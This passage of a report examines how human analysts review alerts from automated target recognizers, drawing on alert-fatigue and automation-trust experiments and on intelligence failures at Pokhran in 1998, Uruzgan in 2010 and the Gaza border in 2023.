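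That may still be a good trade when a miss is much worse than a second look. But the test images also take up review capacity. At 60 deferrals an hour, adding one test image for every five real cases would raise the total to 72 an hour. If test images take as long to review as real cases, the average wait for one of the three analysts in the earlier example would rise from 53 seconds to 2.2 minutes. At 78 deferrals an hour, the same proportion would raise the total to about 94, more than the team can clear.

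Feedback on each test image may matter less than seeing more targets. Becker and colleagues conclude that the images work mainly by making targets seem more common. Epping and colleagues tested this on a commercial labeling platform, where 290 people classified blood cells and received feedback on a third of the images. Cancer cells always made up 20 percent of the other images. People missed fewer cancer cells, and raised more false alarms, when half of the feedback images showed cancer cells than when 20 percent did.

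Test images also show how many targets analysts miss. Airports in many countries monitor screeners by projecting fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and those who fall below a set standard have to retrain. In an exploitation unit, the software would have to identify each test image as a test as soon as the analyst answered, so that a report of a fictitious launcher never reached a pilot or a ground unit.

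### Second readers

A second reader, like a second person on a watch, helps most when the two people miss different targets. The reporting rule also matters. If each reader independently misses 30 percent of targets, the pair misses 9 percent when either can raise a report, but 51 percent when both have to agree.

But people working under the same low prevalence often make the same mistakes. Wolfe's group found that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Later results are mixed. Majority voting can even increase misses, as it did in the blood-cell experiment at 10 percent prevalence. Individuals missed slightly more than half of the cancer cells, so adding voters made a wrong majority more likely.

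Epping and colleagues got better results by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. They corrected each person's answers, averaged nine of them, and then corrected the average, using the images with known answers each time. When 20 percent of the feedback images showed cancer cells, misses fell to about 9 percent, compared with 28 percent for nine yes-or-no votes, and false alarms stayed near 3 percent. Correcting individual answers without correcting the average increased misses, so a unit with one reader per case can't expect the same benefit, and even a whole video crew has fewer than nine people.

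Having a second analyst read every case would cut the number three analysts can clear from 90 an hour to 45, too few to keep up with a recognizer that defers 60 an hour to them. Having a second analyst recheck one in five dismissed cases would take about as much time as the inserted images, but it could recover only about a fifth of the missed targets. Double reading is more practical for still images that can wait until morning than for live video.

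## How frequent false alerts change what analysts do

Even a fully awake analyst with plenty of time may only glance at an alert if the last 20 were wrong. When people respond to alerts more slowly, less carefully or not at all after receiving many, most of them false or unimportant, this is usually called alert fatigue. The problem is well known in hospitals. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) cites research in which operating-room alarms sounded as often as every 4.5 minutes, and up to three-quarters of them were false or a nuisance. In another study it cites, anesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of alarms.

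A figure that low could have several causes, each with a different remedy. The staff may have too many alarms to answer, in which case more people or fewer alarms would help. They may have learned to distrust the alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In that case they respond slowly even when they have time, and may continue to do so for a while after the software improves. Or they may be discounting the alarms for good reason. If an alarm is nearly always wrong and checking it means leaving something important, delaying the check can be right, and training people to trust the alarm more would make matters worse.

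### Twenty-one false alerts for each true one

Analysts often have good reason to discount alerts, because even an accurate recognizer produces mostly false ones when targets are rare. Suppose a recognizer with a 95 percent hit rate and a 2 percent false-alarm rate searches 10,000 image segments, 10 of which contain a target. It would produce about 200 false alerts and 9 or 10 correct ones.

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

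false alerts = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only about one in 22 alerts (4.5 percent) is true. At two minutes each, checking all 209 alerts takes about seven hours, or 44 minutes for each target found. That is a good use of time if the targets are missile launchers, but probably not if they are trucks for a routine count. In general, an alert is worth checking if the chance that it is true, multiplied by the value of finding the target, exceeds the value of the time spent checking.

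If 95 percent of alerts were false, an analyst who dismissed every alert without opening it would be right 95 percent of the time and find nothing. A supervisor who judges analysts by how often their decisions are correct would give this analyst a high score.

Correct alerts can also waste people's time. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe nuisance alerts that concern a problem someone is already handling, belong to another controller or repeat an earlier warning. An exploitation crew would have the same trouble if a recognizer correctly flagged a truck they had already reported to the pilot, and making the recognizer more accurate wouldn't prevent that alert.

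### False alarms and misses in simulated drone flights

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer argued that a warning system's false alarms and misses affect people differently. False alarms should make people less likely to act when an alert sounds (compliance), while misses should make them less likely to trust that nothing is wrong when no alert sounds (reliance).

Suppose a recognizer monitors one feed while an analyst works on another. If it raises many false alarms, the analyst will be slow to look at the first feed when the next alert sounds. If it misses many targets, the analyst will respond to alerts at once but will also keep glancing at the first feed between alerts, so work on the second feed will suffer.

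Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, then at the University of Illinois, tested this idea in a series of simulated drone flights. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes a version with eye tracking. Thirty-nine student pilots flew from one location to the next and reported what they saw at each. On the way, they searched the camera image for small camouflaged targets and watched gauges for faults in the aircraft.

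The software helped only with the gauges. One group worked without it, and another had a version that made no errors. A third group had a version that gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten faults, and a fourth had one that gave one false alarm and missed three faults. The researchers called both imperfect versions 60 percent reliable.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
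|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected when busy | 92 percent | 100 percent | 42 percent | 58 percent |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 23.3 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Looking time spent on gauges when not busy | 13 percent | 6 percent | 11 percent | 19 percent |
| Camouflaged targets found when not busy | 89 percent | 82 percent | 75 percent | 61 percent |

When busy, pilots whose aid gave mostly false alarms detected less than half as many faults as pilots with no aid. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about four seconds for pilots with either of the other aids. They then spent several more seconds checking them before responding.

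Pilots whose aid mostly missed faults looked at the gauges promptly when an alert sounded, but they also watched them more when no alert was sounding. They seemed to find fewer camouflaged targets as a result, although the differences in targets found were only marginally significant.

When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every fault. Distrust of the alerts therefore did the most harm when pilots were busy, so a unit that tests its alerts during a quiet period may not see the problem. The percentages are rough because each pilot encountered only ten faults. The pilots' task, reading a gauge, was also much easier than judging a blurred vehicle.

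### Whether the two effects are independent

False alarms appear to change what people do even when there is no alert, as well as weakening compliance. The pilots whose aid gave mostly false alarms spent about twice as much time on the gauges as those with the perfect aid, even though their aid missed only one fault.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this more thoroughly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, 40 of which included a fault. One aid detected every fault but also gave 32 false alarms. Another gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults.

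Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. Those whose aid missed faults took 0.37 seconds, about the same as those with a perfect aid. That fits Meyer's account. But students with the false-alarm-prone aid also did worse at the joystick task before any alarm had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for those whose aid missed faults, and 131 or less for those with a perfect aid or none. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so false alarms hurt joystick performance at least about as much as misses did.

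Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. Frequent alarms may keep pulling attention away from the other task. People also notice false alarms more easily than misses and may conclude that the whole system is bad without distinguishing the two kinds of error.

A US Naval Research Laboratory experiment also suggests that people judge automated systems as a group. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, had 96 people monitor three automated displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 percent. The participants divided their attention about equally among the displays instead of watching the least reliable one most closely. If analysts do the same, a poor recognizer on one feed could reduce their trust in a good one on another.

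An experiment with a cockpit display seems to show the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots steer while watching for aircraft that would come too close. For 12 pilots, the alert made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 encounters. For another 12, it had a lower threshold and made 16 false alarms and four misses. The second group steered more accurately and were much better at telling dangerous encounters from safe ones (d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89). The researchers could not fully explain such a large improvement.

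The two results don't necessarily conflict. Dixon and colleagues added false alarms to an otherwise perfect aid, whereas Wickens and Colcombe added six false alarms and removed six misses. People may well prefer more false alarms and fewer misses, even if false alarms also weaken their reliance on the aid. The alerts in the cockpit experiment were also more often true, at about 70 percent with the lower threshold, compared with 56 percent for the false-alarm-prone aid in the joystick experiment.

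Meyer's distinction still helps developers decide what to measure, since slow responses to alerts and constant checking between them are different problems. But extra false alarms may contribute to both.

### Cues that point to military targets

Gauges and traffic displays are only loosely similar to imagery. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) studied a closer case in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. They had software look for military targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone, and varied both its reliability and its alert threshold. Dixon and colleagues report that in a similar 2005 experiment, false alarms disrupted the operator's other work at least as much as misses did.

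The US Army Research Laboratory tested target cues in a simulated tank. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes two experiments in which students acted as the gunner while controlling a robot and answering questions over a radio. A belt cued them to enemy soldiers by vibrating in the direction of the target, and in some conditions an icon also appeared on the screen. They also had to report civilians, but got no cues for them.

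In the first experiment, the cues were always right. The 20 students found more enemy soldiers with the cues, but the share of civilians they found fell from 45 to 28 percent. A recognizer that alerts video analysts only to weapons or vehicles could also make them less likely to notice the civilians they have to warn pilots about, even if every alert is correct.

In the second experiment, the cues were 60 percent reliable. Twelve students received cues for all ten enemy soldiers along with eight false alarms, and another twelve received cues for only two soldiers, with no false alarms. Students who said they could control their attention well found similar numbers of enemy soldiers with either kind of cue. Those who reported poor control did well when the software cued every soldier but badly when it missed most of them, apparently because they trusted the absence of a cue. The groups were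 very small, but if this explanation is right, the same alerts could lead one analyst to distrust the software and another to trust it too much.

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) tested 22 Army drone operators in the Army's flight simulator. Software alerted the operators to possible targets, which they had to verify. For some operators, the software was 90 percent accurate, with 10 percent false positives. For others, it was 70 percent accurate, with 30 percent false positives.

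The researchers expected this difference to change how much operators trusted the software, but it did not reliably do so. The gap in trust between the two versions was largest among the most fatigued operators, who trusted the accurate version more and the inaccurate version less than their rested colleagues did. With two versions and three levels of fatigue, each combination had only about four operators, so that pattern may not appear in a larger sample. The study mainly shows that operators' trust may not follow a recognizer's accuracy as closely as its developers expect.

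### The 70 percent figure

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), an often-cited review of 20 studies, found that people did worse with an automated aid than with none when the aid was less than about 70 percent reliable.

Later papers disagree about how people behave below that threshold. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* takes the review to mean that operators often ignore such alerts. Wickens and Colcombe, who put the threshold nearer 75 percent, cite the review as evidence that people may keep relying on an aid they would do better to ignore. The second reading more easily explains how an aid can make performance worse, because people who fully ignored an aid should perform about as well as they would without it.

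Reliability here means the share of all the software's decisions that are correct. When targets are rare, software can score high on this measure even if most of its alerts are false. The recognizer that searches 10,000 segments is 98 percent reliable, although more than 95 percent of its alerts are false. A program that never raised an alert would be 99.9 percent reliable on the same segments. A score well above the 70 percent line therefore does not show that a recognizer's alerts are worth checking.

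The figure also combines false alarms and misses, which affect performance in different ways. It is an average across laboratory tasks, and the crossover point for a particular job should depend on how well people do it without help and how busy they are. In the simulated drone flights, a 60 percent reliable aid measurably harmed fault detection only when the pilots were busy.

The comparison also assumes that a person could do the whole job alone. At 30 seconds per segment, an analyst would need 83 hours to search 10,000 segments, so without the recognizer most of them might go unseen. Checking its 209 alerts takes seven hours and can reveal nine or ten targets. Even with 21 false alerts for each true one, the recognizer may be far better than none if analysts keep checking its alerts properly.

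### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Laboratory results might exaggerate the cry-wolf effect, because students in an experiment lose little by ignoring an alarm. The effect can also be tested in real work among air traffic controllers, whose software warns them when two aircraft are about to come too close or one is about to fly too low.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to examine 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert, respond late or let aircraft come too close. They often acted before the alert sounded.

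A Federal Aviation Administration study by Allendoerfer and colleagues covered 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings at 22 facilities. At the centers that handle aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond to 62 percent of the conflict alerts or 91 percent of the altitude warnings. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, so these rates may not indicate severe alert fatigue. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were unnecessary, including correct alerts about problems controllers had already noticed.

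Much of what looked like neglect was therefore reasonable discounting of alerts. The number of unanswered alerts doesn't show whether people have become careless. To judge that, a supervisor needs to know how they respond to true alerts about problems they don't already know about.

Analysts will probably do worse than controllers. Controllers follow the same aircraft that the software monitors, so they can often judge an alert from what they already know. An analyst who receives an alert from a set of 10,000 segments has probably never seen that segment before. Less than 5 percent of the analyst's alerts may be true, compared with about half in the radar study. The study also compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

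Air traffic control has had problems with false alerts too. The Federal Aviation Administration requested a study after incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. An earlier accident investigation found that someone had muffled an altitude-warning speaker with paper and masking tape. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2024) says nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to switch off their safety systems completely.

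Most alerts can be false even when there are few of them. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace were false. That is about one alert a day, so controllers could easily have answered them all. If they ignored a true one, it would be because they had learned to expect a false alarm, and hiring more controllers would not help.

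### Accepting whatever the software proposes

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and approve alerts without checking them. An analyst who did this with the 209 alerts would report about 200 targets that don't exist. The unit would appear to have human review, but its error rate would be the same as the software's.

The same person can make both mistakes. In the joystick experiment, students with the false-alarm-prone aid responded slowly to true alarms but still accepted 35 percent of the false ones. They had learned to doubt the aid, but checking a difficult gauge didn't always give them the right answer. An analyst checking a blurred vehicle could have the same trouble.

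People may go wrong more often by trusting the software when it gives no alert than by accepting a false one. In the Naval Research Laboratory experiment, people overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm at least prompts someone to look. A miss produces no alert, so asking people to be more skeptical of alerts would not help them find the target.

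In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) had 101 students supervise several simulated drones with advice from software. Students with more demanding work depended less on the software, although it was quite reliable and busy people might be expected to accept more advice to save effort. Conscientious students were especially likely to override it. In Wohleber's two-hour experiment (*Vigilance and Automation*, 2019), students also took less of the software's advice as time went on.

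Students in a simulation may care less about getting through the work than a crew with a growing queue does. Still, these results suggest that overloaded analysts may reject good advice rather than approve everything. A unit can check which is happening by measuring how often its analysts accept correct and incorrect suggestions on cases with known answers.

### Raising the threshold

The most direct way to reduce false alerts is to raise the recognizer's alert threshold, but this also reduces true alerts. The table shows this trade-off for the recognizer in the earlier example, using the usual normal-curve model and holding sensitivity constant at a d′ of 3.7.

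| False-alarm rate | Targets that trigger an alert (of 10) | False alerts | False alerts for each true one | Time to check all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 9.5 | 200 | 21 | 7 hours |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 100 | 11 | 3.6 hours |
| 0.5 percent | 8.7 | 50 | 5.7 | 2 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 7.3 | 10 | 1.4 | 35 minutes |

Removing the first 100 false alerts means missing about a third of a target on average, while going from 50 false alerts to 10 means missing about 1.4 targets. A unit looking for something rare and dangerous might accept the first reduction but refuse the second.

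A higher threshold could even increase the number of targets analysts find, if it makes them check alerts more carefully. Suppose analysts check every alert properly at the 0.5 percent setting, but the many false alerts at the 2 percent setting lead them to dismiss some true ones. They would find more targets at 0.5 percent if they dismissed more than about 9 percent of the true alerts at 2 percent. Inserting test images with known answers could show whether they dismiss that many.

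Wickens and Colcombe instead supported a low alert threshold, because the pilots in their experiment did better with more false alarms and fewer misses. But they warned against applying this to much rarer events, where well under half of the alerts may be true. Nearly all of an analyst's alerts may be for such events.

Deferring the cases that no longer trigger an alert would save analysts no time. Deferrals that turn up nothing might reduce analysts' trust less than false alerts do, but none of the experiments above compared the two.

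### Graded alerts, duplicates and evidence

Software can label weak alerts instead of discarding them. A graded alert might distinguish "probable target" from "possible target", so that people can decide how quickly to respond. Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level alert, with a middle level for close calls, and found no general benefit. Pilots steered slightly worse with it in the first experiment, and they were no better at detecting conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe also cite a 1988 experiment in which graded alerts helped people who had a difficult second task, and a 2002 experiment in which they made visual search more accurate. The evidence is mixed, at least for people who have to interpret each grade while doing something else.

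Grades may be more useful for deciding which alerts to open first. If the recognizer in the table marked everything above the 0.5 percent setting as probable, that group would contain 8.7 of the 9.5 true alerts but only 28 percent of all alerts. Analysts could check it in about two hours. The other 151 alerts would contain less than one target on average, so a unit could leave them for a quiet period or sample them. The risk is that analysts would soon learn to ignore these lower-graded alerts entirely, since almost all of them would be false.

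Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend grading warnings differently, making them more conspicuous as the situation becomes more urgent. An exploitation unit would need to know both how certain a sighting is and how urgent it is, since a doubtful sighting beside a convoy may deserve attention before a clear one in an empty field.

Grouping duplicate alerts misses fewer targets than raising the alert threshold. A recognizer that examines every frame of 30-frame-per-second video could detect the same parked truck 1,800 times in a minute. Software that follows the truck from frame to frame can raise one alert for all of those detections. This works for false alarms too, because a rock that looks like a truck in one frame will probably look like one in the next. But the software may mistakenly merge two vehicles or hide a change that matters, such as the truck driving away.

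For that reason, Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend that suppression work like a snooze button, so that an alert returns if the situation meets new criteria. An analyst could dismiss the alert for the parked truck and get another only if the truck moved or someone approached it. This would also reduce correct but useless alerts, which a higher threshold might not remove.

Showing the evidence makes each alert quicker to check. If an alert opens with the relevant part of the image, an earlier image of the same spot and a short clip, an analyst may be able to dismiss an obvious error in seconds. At 15 seconds each, all 209 alerts would take about 52 minutes instead of seven hours. But a quick look could lead analysts to miss difficult targets, especially when so few alerts are true, so they should be able to open the full image without losing their place in the queue.

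Better evidence may make analysts trust the software less, because it makes some mistakes obvious. Wilson and colleagues cite research showing that trust falls when automation makes a mistake on a target that people find easy to identify. Seeing a clear picture of a rock labeled "truck" may lower an analyst's trust in this way, but it also helps the analyst learn which alerts to doubt.

A confidence score alone seems a weak substitute for the picture. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which a fairly accurate aid (d′ = 3) gave people both a judgment and a confidence estimate. People still used the aid poorly, combining its judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

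## What failed in four real operations

Real failures usually have several causes, whereas an experiment can isolate one cause of a missed target. Investigators of the operations described here learned a good deal about what people saw and whom they told, but they seldom counted how many images or messages each person had to handle. Claims that overload caused the failures therefore often rest on inference.

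### India's nuclear tests, May 1998

In late 1995, US analysts studying satellite images noticed preparations for an underground nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's western desert. The US ambassador showed Indian officials some of the images, and India called off the test. India tested at the same site on May 11, 1998, and US intelligence gave no warning.

India had learned from the pictures what to hide. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes crews who worked at night and returned heavy machines to their old parking spots by dawn. They hung netting over the shafts and covered cables with sand and plants. Visiting scientists wore army fatigues to look like maintenance troops from above. An analyst who compared one day's picture with the previous one would have found little change.

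CBS News, in *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, cites a Washington Post report that a satellite recorded clear evidence that India was preparing a nuclear test at midnight on Sunday, six hours before the explosions. Earlier images had looked normal, so none of the analysts responsible for India's nuclear program were on duty. They saw the new images when they came to work on Monday, after the test. Time magazine's account, excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *May 1998 Intelligence News* (1998), similarly reports that the US imagery agency was processing pictures of India on a routine schedule.

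Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998) gives a different version, also credited to the Post. A satellite photographed bulldozers near the site on May 8, and shortly after 3 a.m. on May 11 an analyst noticed a picture of fences being taken down. Experienced officers arrived to review it nearly five hours later. If this is right, someone did look in time, and the delay came at the second review.

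In both versions, the people best able to interpret the picture were away during the few hours when it could have served as a warning. Neither version mentions a backlog. A team with plenty of spare capacity on average can still leave an urgent case waiting all night if nobody covers the night shift.

CIA director George Tenet gave retired admiral David Jeremiah ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report is classified, but he described its findings at a press conference, and the Federation of American Scientists (1998) has published the transcript. He put most weight on US analysts' and policymakers' shared assumption that India's new government, once in office, would back away from its election platform's promise to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal, as a Western party might.

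Jeremiah also described a shortage of people to read what the satellites collected. "There is an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor," he said. One analyst was regularly assigned to the task. For the review, Jeremiah had ten analysts spend five days going through everything available on the test areas, which would have taken one person ten working weeks. Even knowing that India had gone on to test, they could only begin to piece together signs that something might be happening. There had been activity at the site throughout the 1990s. India had tested only once before, in 1974, so a test was the sort of rare target that even fresh analysts tend to miss.

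A reporter asked whether assigning so few people to the problem was a failure. Jeremiah said it was a question of "how do you allocate resources in a time of scarcity." He also rejected the word "complacency," because many people in the agencies had been working on India's nuclear program.

Best (1998) also told Congress, in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, that the agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly. Best thought it "perversely easier" to justify expensive collection systems than more analysts to read what the systems produced.

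Good evidence shows that the agencies collected more imagery than their analysts could read, but it is only an inference that this surplus delayed the midnight picture. The more direct explanation is that India was a low priority and the analysts who covered it were at home. The agencies had made a similar mistake with India's 1974 test. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) published the findings of an internal review of that test, in which reviewers blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies. A later memo recommended making sure that interpreters examined the imagery analysts had requested.

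More analysts might still not have been enough. Diamond (1998) reports in *India able to evade satellites* that Tenet told lawmakers India had chosen a period of frequent sandstorms so that dust would hide the ground from satellites. Clark repeats a story that India also drew the satellites away by staging activity at a distant missile range, but Jeremiah told reporters he gave the story little credence. He also doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests this time.

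### The Uruzgan airstrike, February 2010

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, a US Special Forces team of 12 landed with about 50 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, to search for a bomb factory. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), the crew of a gunship overhead found vehicles five or six kilometers away at 4:54 a.m. Interpreters were hearing insurgents call over the radio for fighters to gather, and the team suspected the vehicles were bringing them.

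The gunship was low on fuel, so a Predator crew in Nevada took over the watch. About three and a half hours later, on the ground commander's orders, US helicopters fired on the vehicles. By then there were three, carrying more than 30 civilians. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

A team of video analysts, called screeners, watched the drone's feed from Hurlburt Field in Florida. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) describes how they worked. The primary screener, a civilian contractor, oversaw six enlisted analysts and typed the team's observations into a chat room. In Nevada, the drone crew's intelligence coordinator read the messages to the pilot, and the pilot radioed an air controller who was with the ground commander.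 The screeners couldn't speak to the commander and didn't know what the pilot was telling him.

Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale, who led the military's investigation, collected the chat messages, the crew's recorded conversation and sworn interviews. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory, uses these records to reconstruct the night almost minute by minute. Four exchanges matter most here.

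| Local time | Screeners' message | Drone crew's reaction | What the ground team heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | A man in the truck has a possible weapon | Agreed | "Possible rifle" |
| 5:36 to 5:38 | One child near a vehicle, then two | Disputed it and asked for a review | "Two possible children" |
| About 7:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving the area and are too far away to be flanking | "May be flanking, too soon to tell" | Nothing |
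| After 7:30 | 21 men, no women, two possible children | Judged the children to be about 12 | The same count, then "early teens," then "only one adolescent" |

The crew needed much less evidence to accept a weapon than a child. After the first message about a child, the pilot asked angrily why the screeners were so quick to call children but not a rifle. The messages in the chat printout had no "possible" before "children," and the pilot told McHale that he added the word when the crew was unsure of a call. Adding it to a single message is reasonable, but the crew was readier to doubt sightings that counted against a strike, and the ground commander, who couldn't see the vehicles, couldn't correct for this.

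The transcripts show that the pilot passed on a weakened version of the Florida analysts' warnings about children. He never passed on their judgment that the vehicles were driving away. That judgment was probably the most useful thing they had to offer, because the commander believed the vehicles were flanking him (circling around to attack from the side). Early press accounts oversimplified the failure. According to *Military Intelligence Taps Social Networking Skills*, officials said that the analysts had warned about children two or three times and the pilot hadn't passed the warnings on.

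One of the screeners told McHale that the crew was quick to disregard the screeners' assessments and that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way." The pilot, however, thought that warning of a flanking move was the "most conservative" choice because it protected the troops on the ground. He considered missing an attack the worst mistake and set his criterion to avoid it.

#### Whether overload was to blame

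Nearly a year after the strike, Air Force and Army officials offered another explanation, that information overload was an underlying cause (Shanker and Richtel, 2011, *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*). The drone crew had to watch video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry, speaking anonymously, called overload "an accurate description" and thought the deaths would have been prevented "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately."

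The same article describes the workload elsewhere in the system. A 25-year-old lieutenant at a ground station in Virginia watched ten overhead screens for 12 hours a day, with up to 30 chats open, a phone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other.

It fits the events in Uruzgan less well. The drone crew read the messages about children aloud within a minute or two and argued about them, so the messages weren't lost among the other text. The coordinator also answered the message that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking, so he had evidently read it. Soon afterward the vehicles stopped for repairs for half an hour or more, so the crew had a quiet period in which to tell the ground team about the screeners' doubts.

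McHale found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes him calling their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional." He did not mention overload in his published findings, and the US Air Force (2010) listed discrepancies in communication, experience and decision-making. Overload may still have contributed, since people under pressure find it easier to keep an existing interpretation than to rethink it. But the claim that it contributed to this strike is still officials' opinion, while the messages the crew dismissed are on record.

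The screeners had enough people. Around 5:30 their commander in Florida doubled every position on the crew because there were several vehicles and dozens of passengers to watch. The extra staff couldn't make the video clearer, though, and the screeners made mistakes too. They reported no women, although there were women among the passengers. The primary screener also changed "children" to "adolescents" after estimating the children's ages at between 7 and 13. McHale nevertheless found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had "negatively influenced the engagement."

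The passengers were easier to identify from closer up. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they realized from the brightly colored clothing that women and children were there. A second reader of the drone's video would have seen the same small, blurred figures as the first.

#### The officers who watched the same video

The drone's feed also played on a large screen at the Special Forces operations center in Kandahar. The captain in charge that night had been in the job for three weeks, with little training, and usually had eight to ten operations to monitor at once. The three more senior officers were asleep. Nobody at the center logged anything between 5:36 and about 7:30, and McHale called the captain's monitoring "a pretty passive kind of watching."

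The night staff were probably paying attention, although that failure resembles the lapses in the vigilance experiments. When the day shift arrived at 7:35, the new captain found them "fixated" on the screen, but nobody had asked them to decide anything.

The new captain needed 15 to 20 minutes to catch up. He then noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and fetched the center's lawyer, who saw no sign of hostile intent and advised against an airstrike. The officers agreed to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. This careful review was hours overdue and came too late. The ground commander didn't know about it and was already preparing to have his own helicopters attack.

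The video could also mislead people who hadn't followed the vehicles' route. At another headquarters, a colonel who had just walked in saw the vehicles moving along a road, concluded that they were approaching Khod, and called Kandahar to urge a strike. McHale's team later pointed out that an icon in the corner of the picture showed which way the vehicles were heading, and that they were not driving toward the village. "Well I missed that," he replied. One of McHale's officers put the vehicles about 5.5 kilometers from the village when the gunship found them and 15 kilometers away when the helicopters attacked.

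In Uruzgan, nobody had settled how soon the vehicles could reach the ground commander. He thought they could do it in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer in Kandahar guessed 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots guessed about three hours. On the longest estimate, there was time to stop the vehicles and search them. The people with maps and the person making the decision were working from different deadlines. If an analyst's review has to finish before a deadline, someone has to work out the deadline first.

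Based on these findings, Gen. Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, approved better training for command posts and standard terminology for use under stress. He also reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. His command's summary of the changes includes nothing about hiring more analysts or reducing the number of chats.

### The observers on the Gaza border

Until October 7, 2023, young Israeli soldiers, nearly all of them women, watched the Gaza border on camera feeds around the clock. Many worked at the Nahal Oz base, close to the fence. They made their warnings in the months before the Hamas attack without recognition software, so the case is evidence about how officers treat analysts' reports, not about alert fatigue among analysts.

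The Times of Israel reported in October 2023 that the observers had been describing unusual activity for at least three months. They saw Hamas fighters training several times a day, digging holes and placing explosives along the border. One former observer recalled seeing people approach the fence with maps and examine the ground. When she reported this, she was told they were farmers. The soldiers said that those who received the reports took no action.

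Survivors gave these accounts to journalists from memory within weeks of the attack, and people who remember a disaster tend to remember the warnings that came true. But the accounts agree with one another, and they describe sightings that observers made and reported. If the accounts are accurate, inattention at the screen did not cause the failure over those months.

The officers' reasons for dismissing the reports are harder to establish. They may have stopped reacting after many reports of drills that led to no attack. They may also have been convinced that Hamas didn't want a war, in which case even a first report would have made little impression. The military's plans support the second explanation. According to Israel Hayom (2025), the military's inquiry described a dangerous but less likely scenario in which three companies of Hamas commandos raided the area at closely spaced times.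 With expectations of that size, officers could have interpreted fighters practicing near the fence as preparation for a raid or as ordinary training.

JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports that intelligence staff detected the first signs of an invasion at around 9 p.m., about nine and a half hours before the attack. Yet the morning at Nahal Oz began as routine, with no warning and no unusual report. However they interpreted these signs, the intelligence staff didn't alert the observers watching the fence. If the observers had known, they might have reported smaller movements, and the base could have woken its troops.

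The base was short of soldiers to defend it that morning. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* puts the number present at 162, about half the usual weekday figure, under a policy that the military's General Staff had introduced a few years earlier. About 215 attackers killed 53 soldiers there and abducted ten, seven of them observers, according to JNS.

Hamas had planned to attack when the base was short of soldiers. Its fighters studied hundreds of social media posts by soldiers there, and their plan recommended attacking at first light on a weekend or a Jewish holiday, when some of the soldiers would be on leave. India had likewise moved people and equipment at Pokhran when satellites were not overhead. Average staffing is a poor guide to safety against an opponent who can choose when to act. If a unit sets its deferral rate by the number of analysts on an ordinary weekday,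 the most important cases may arrive on a holiday morning, when fewer analysts are on duty to review them.

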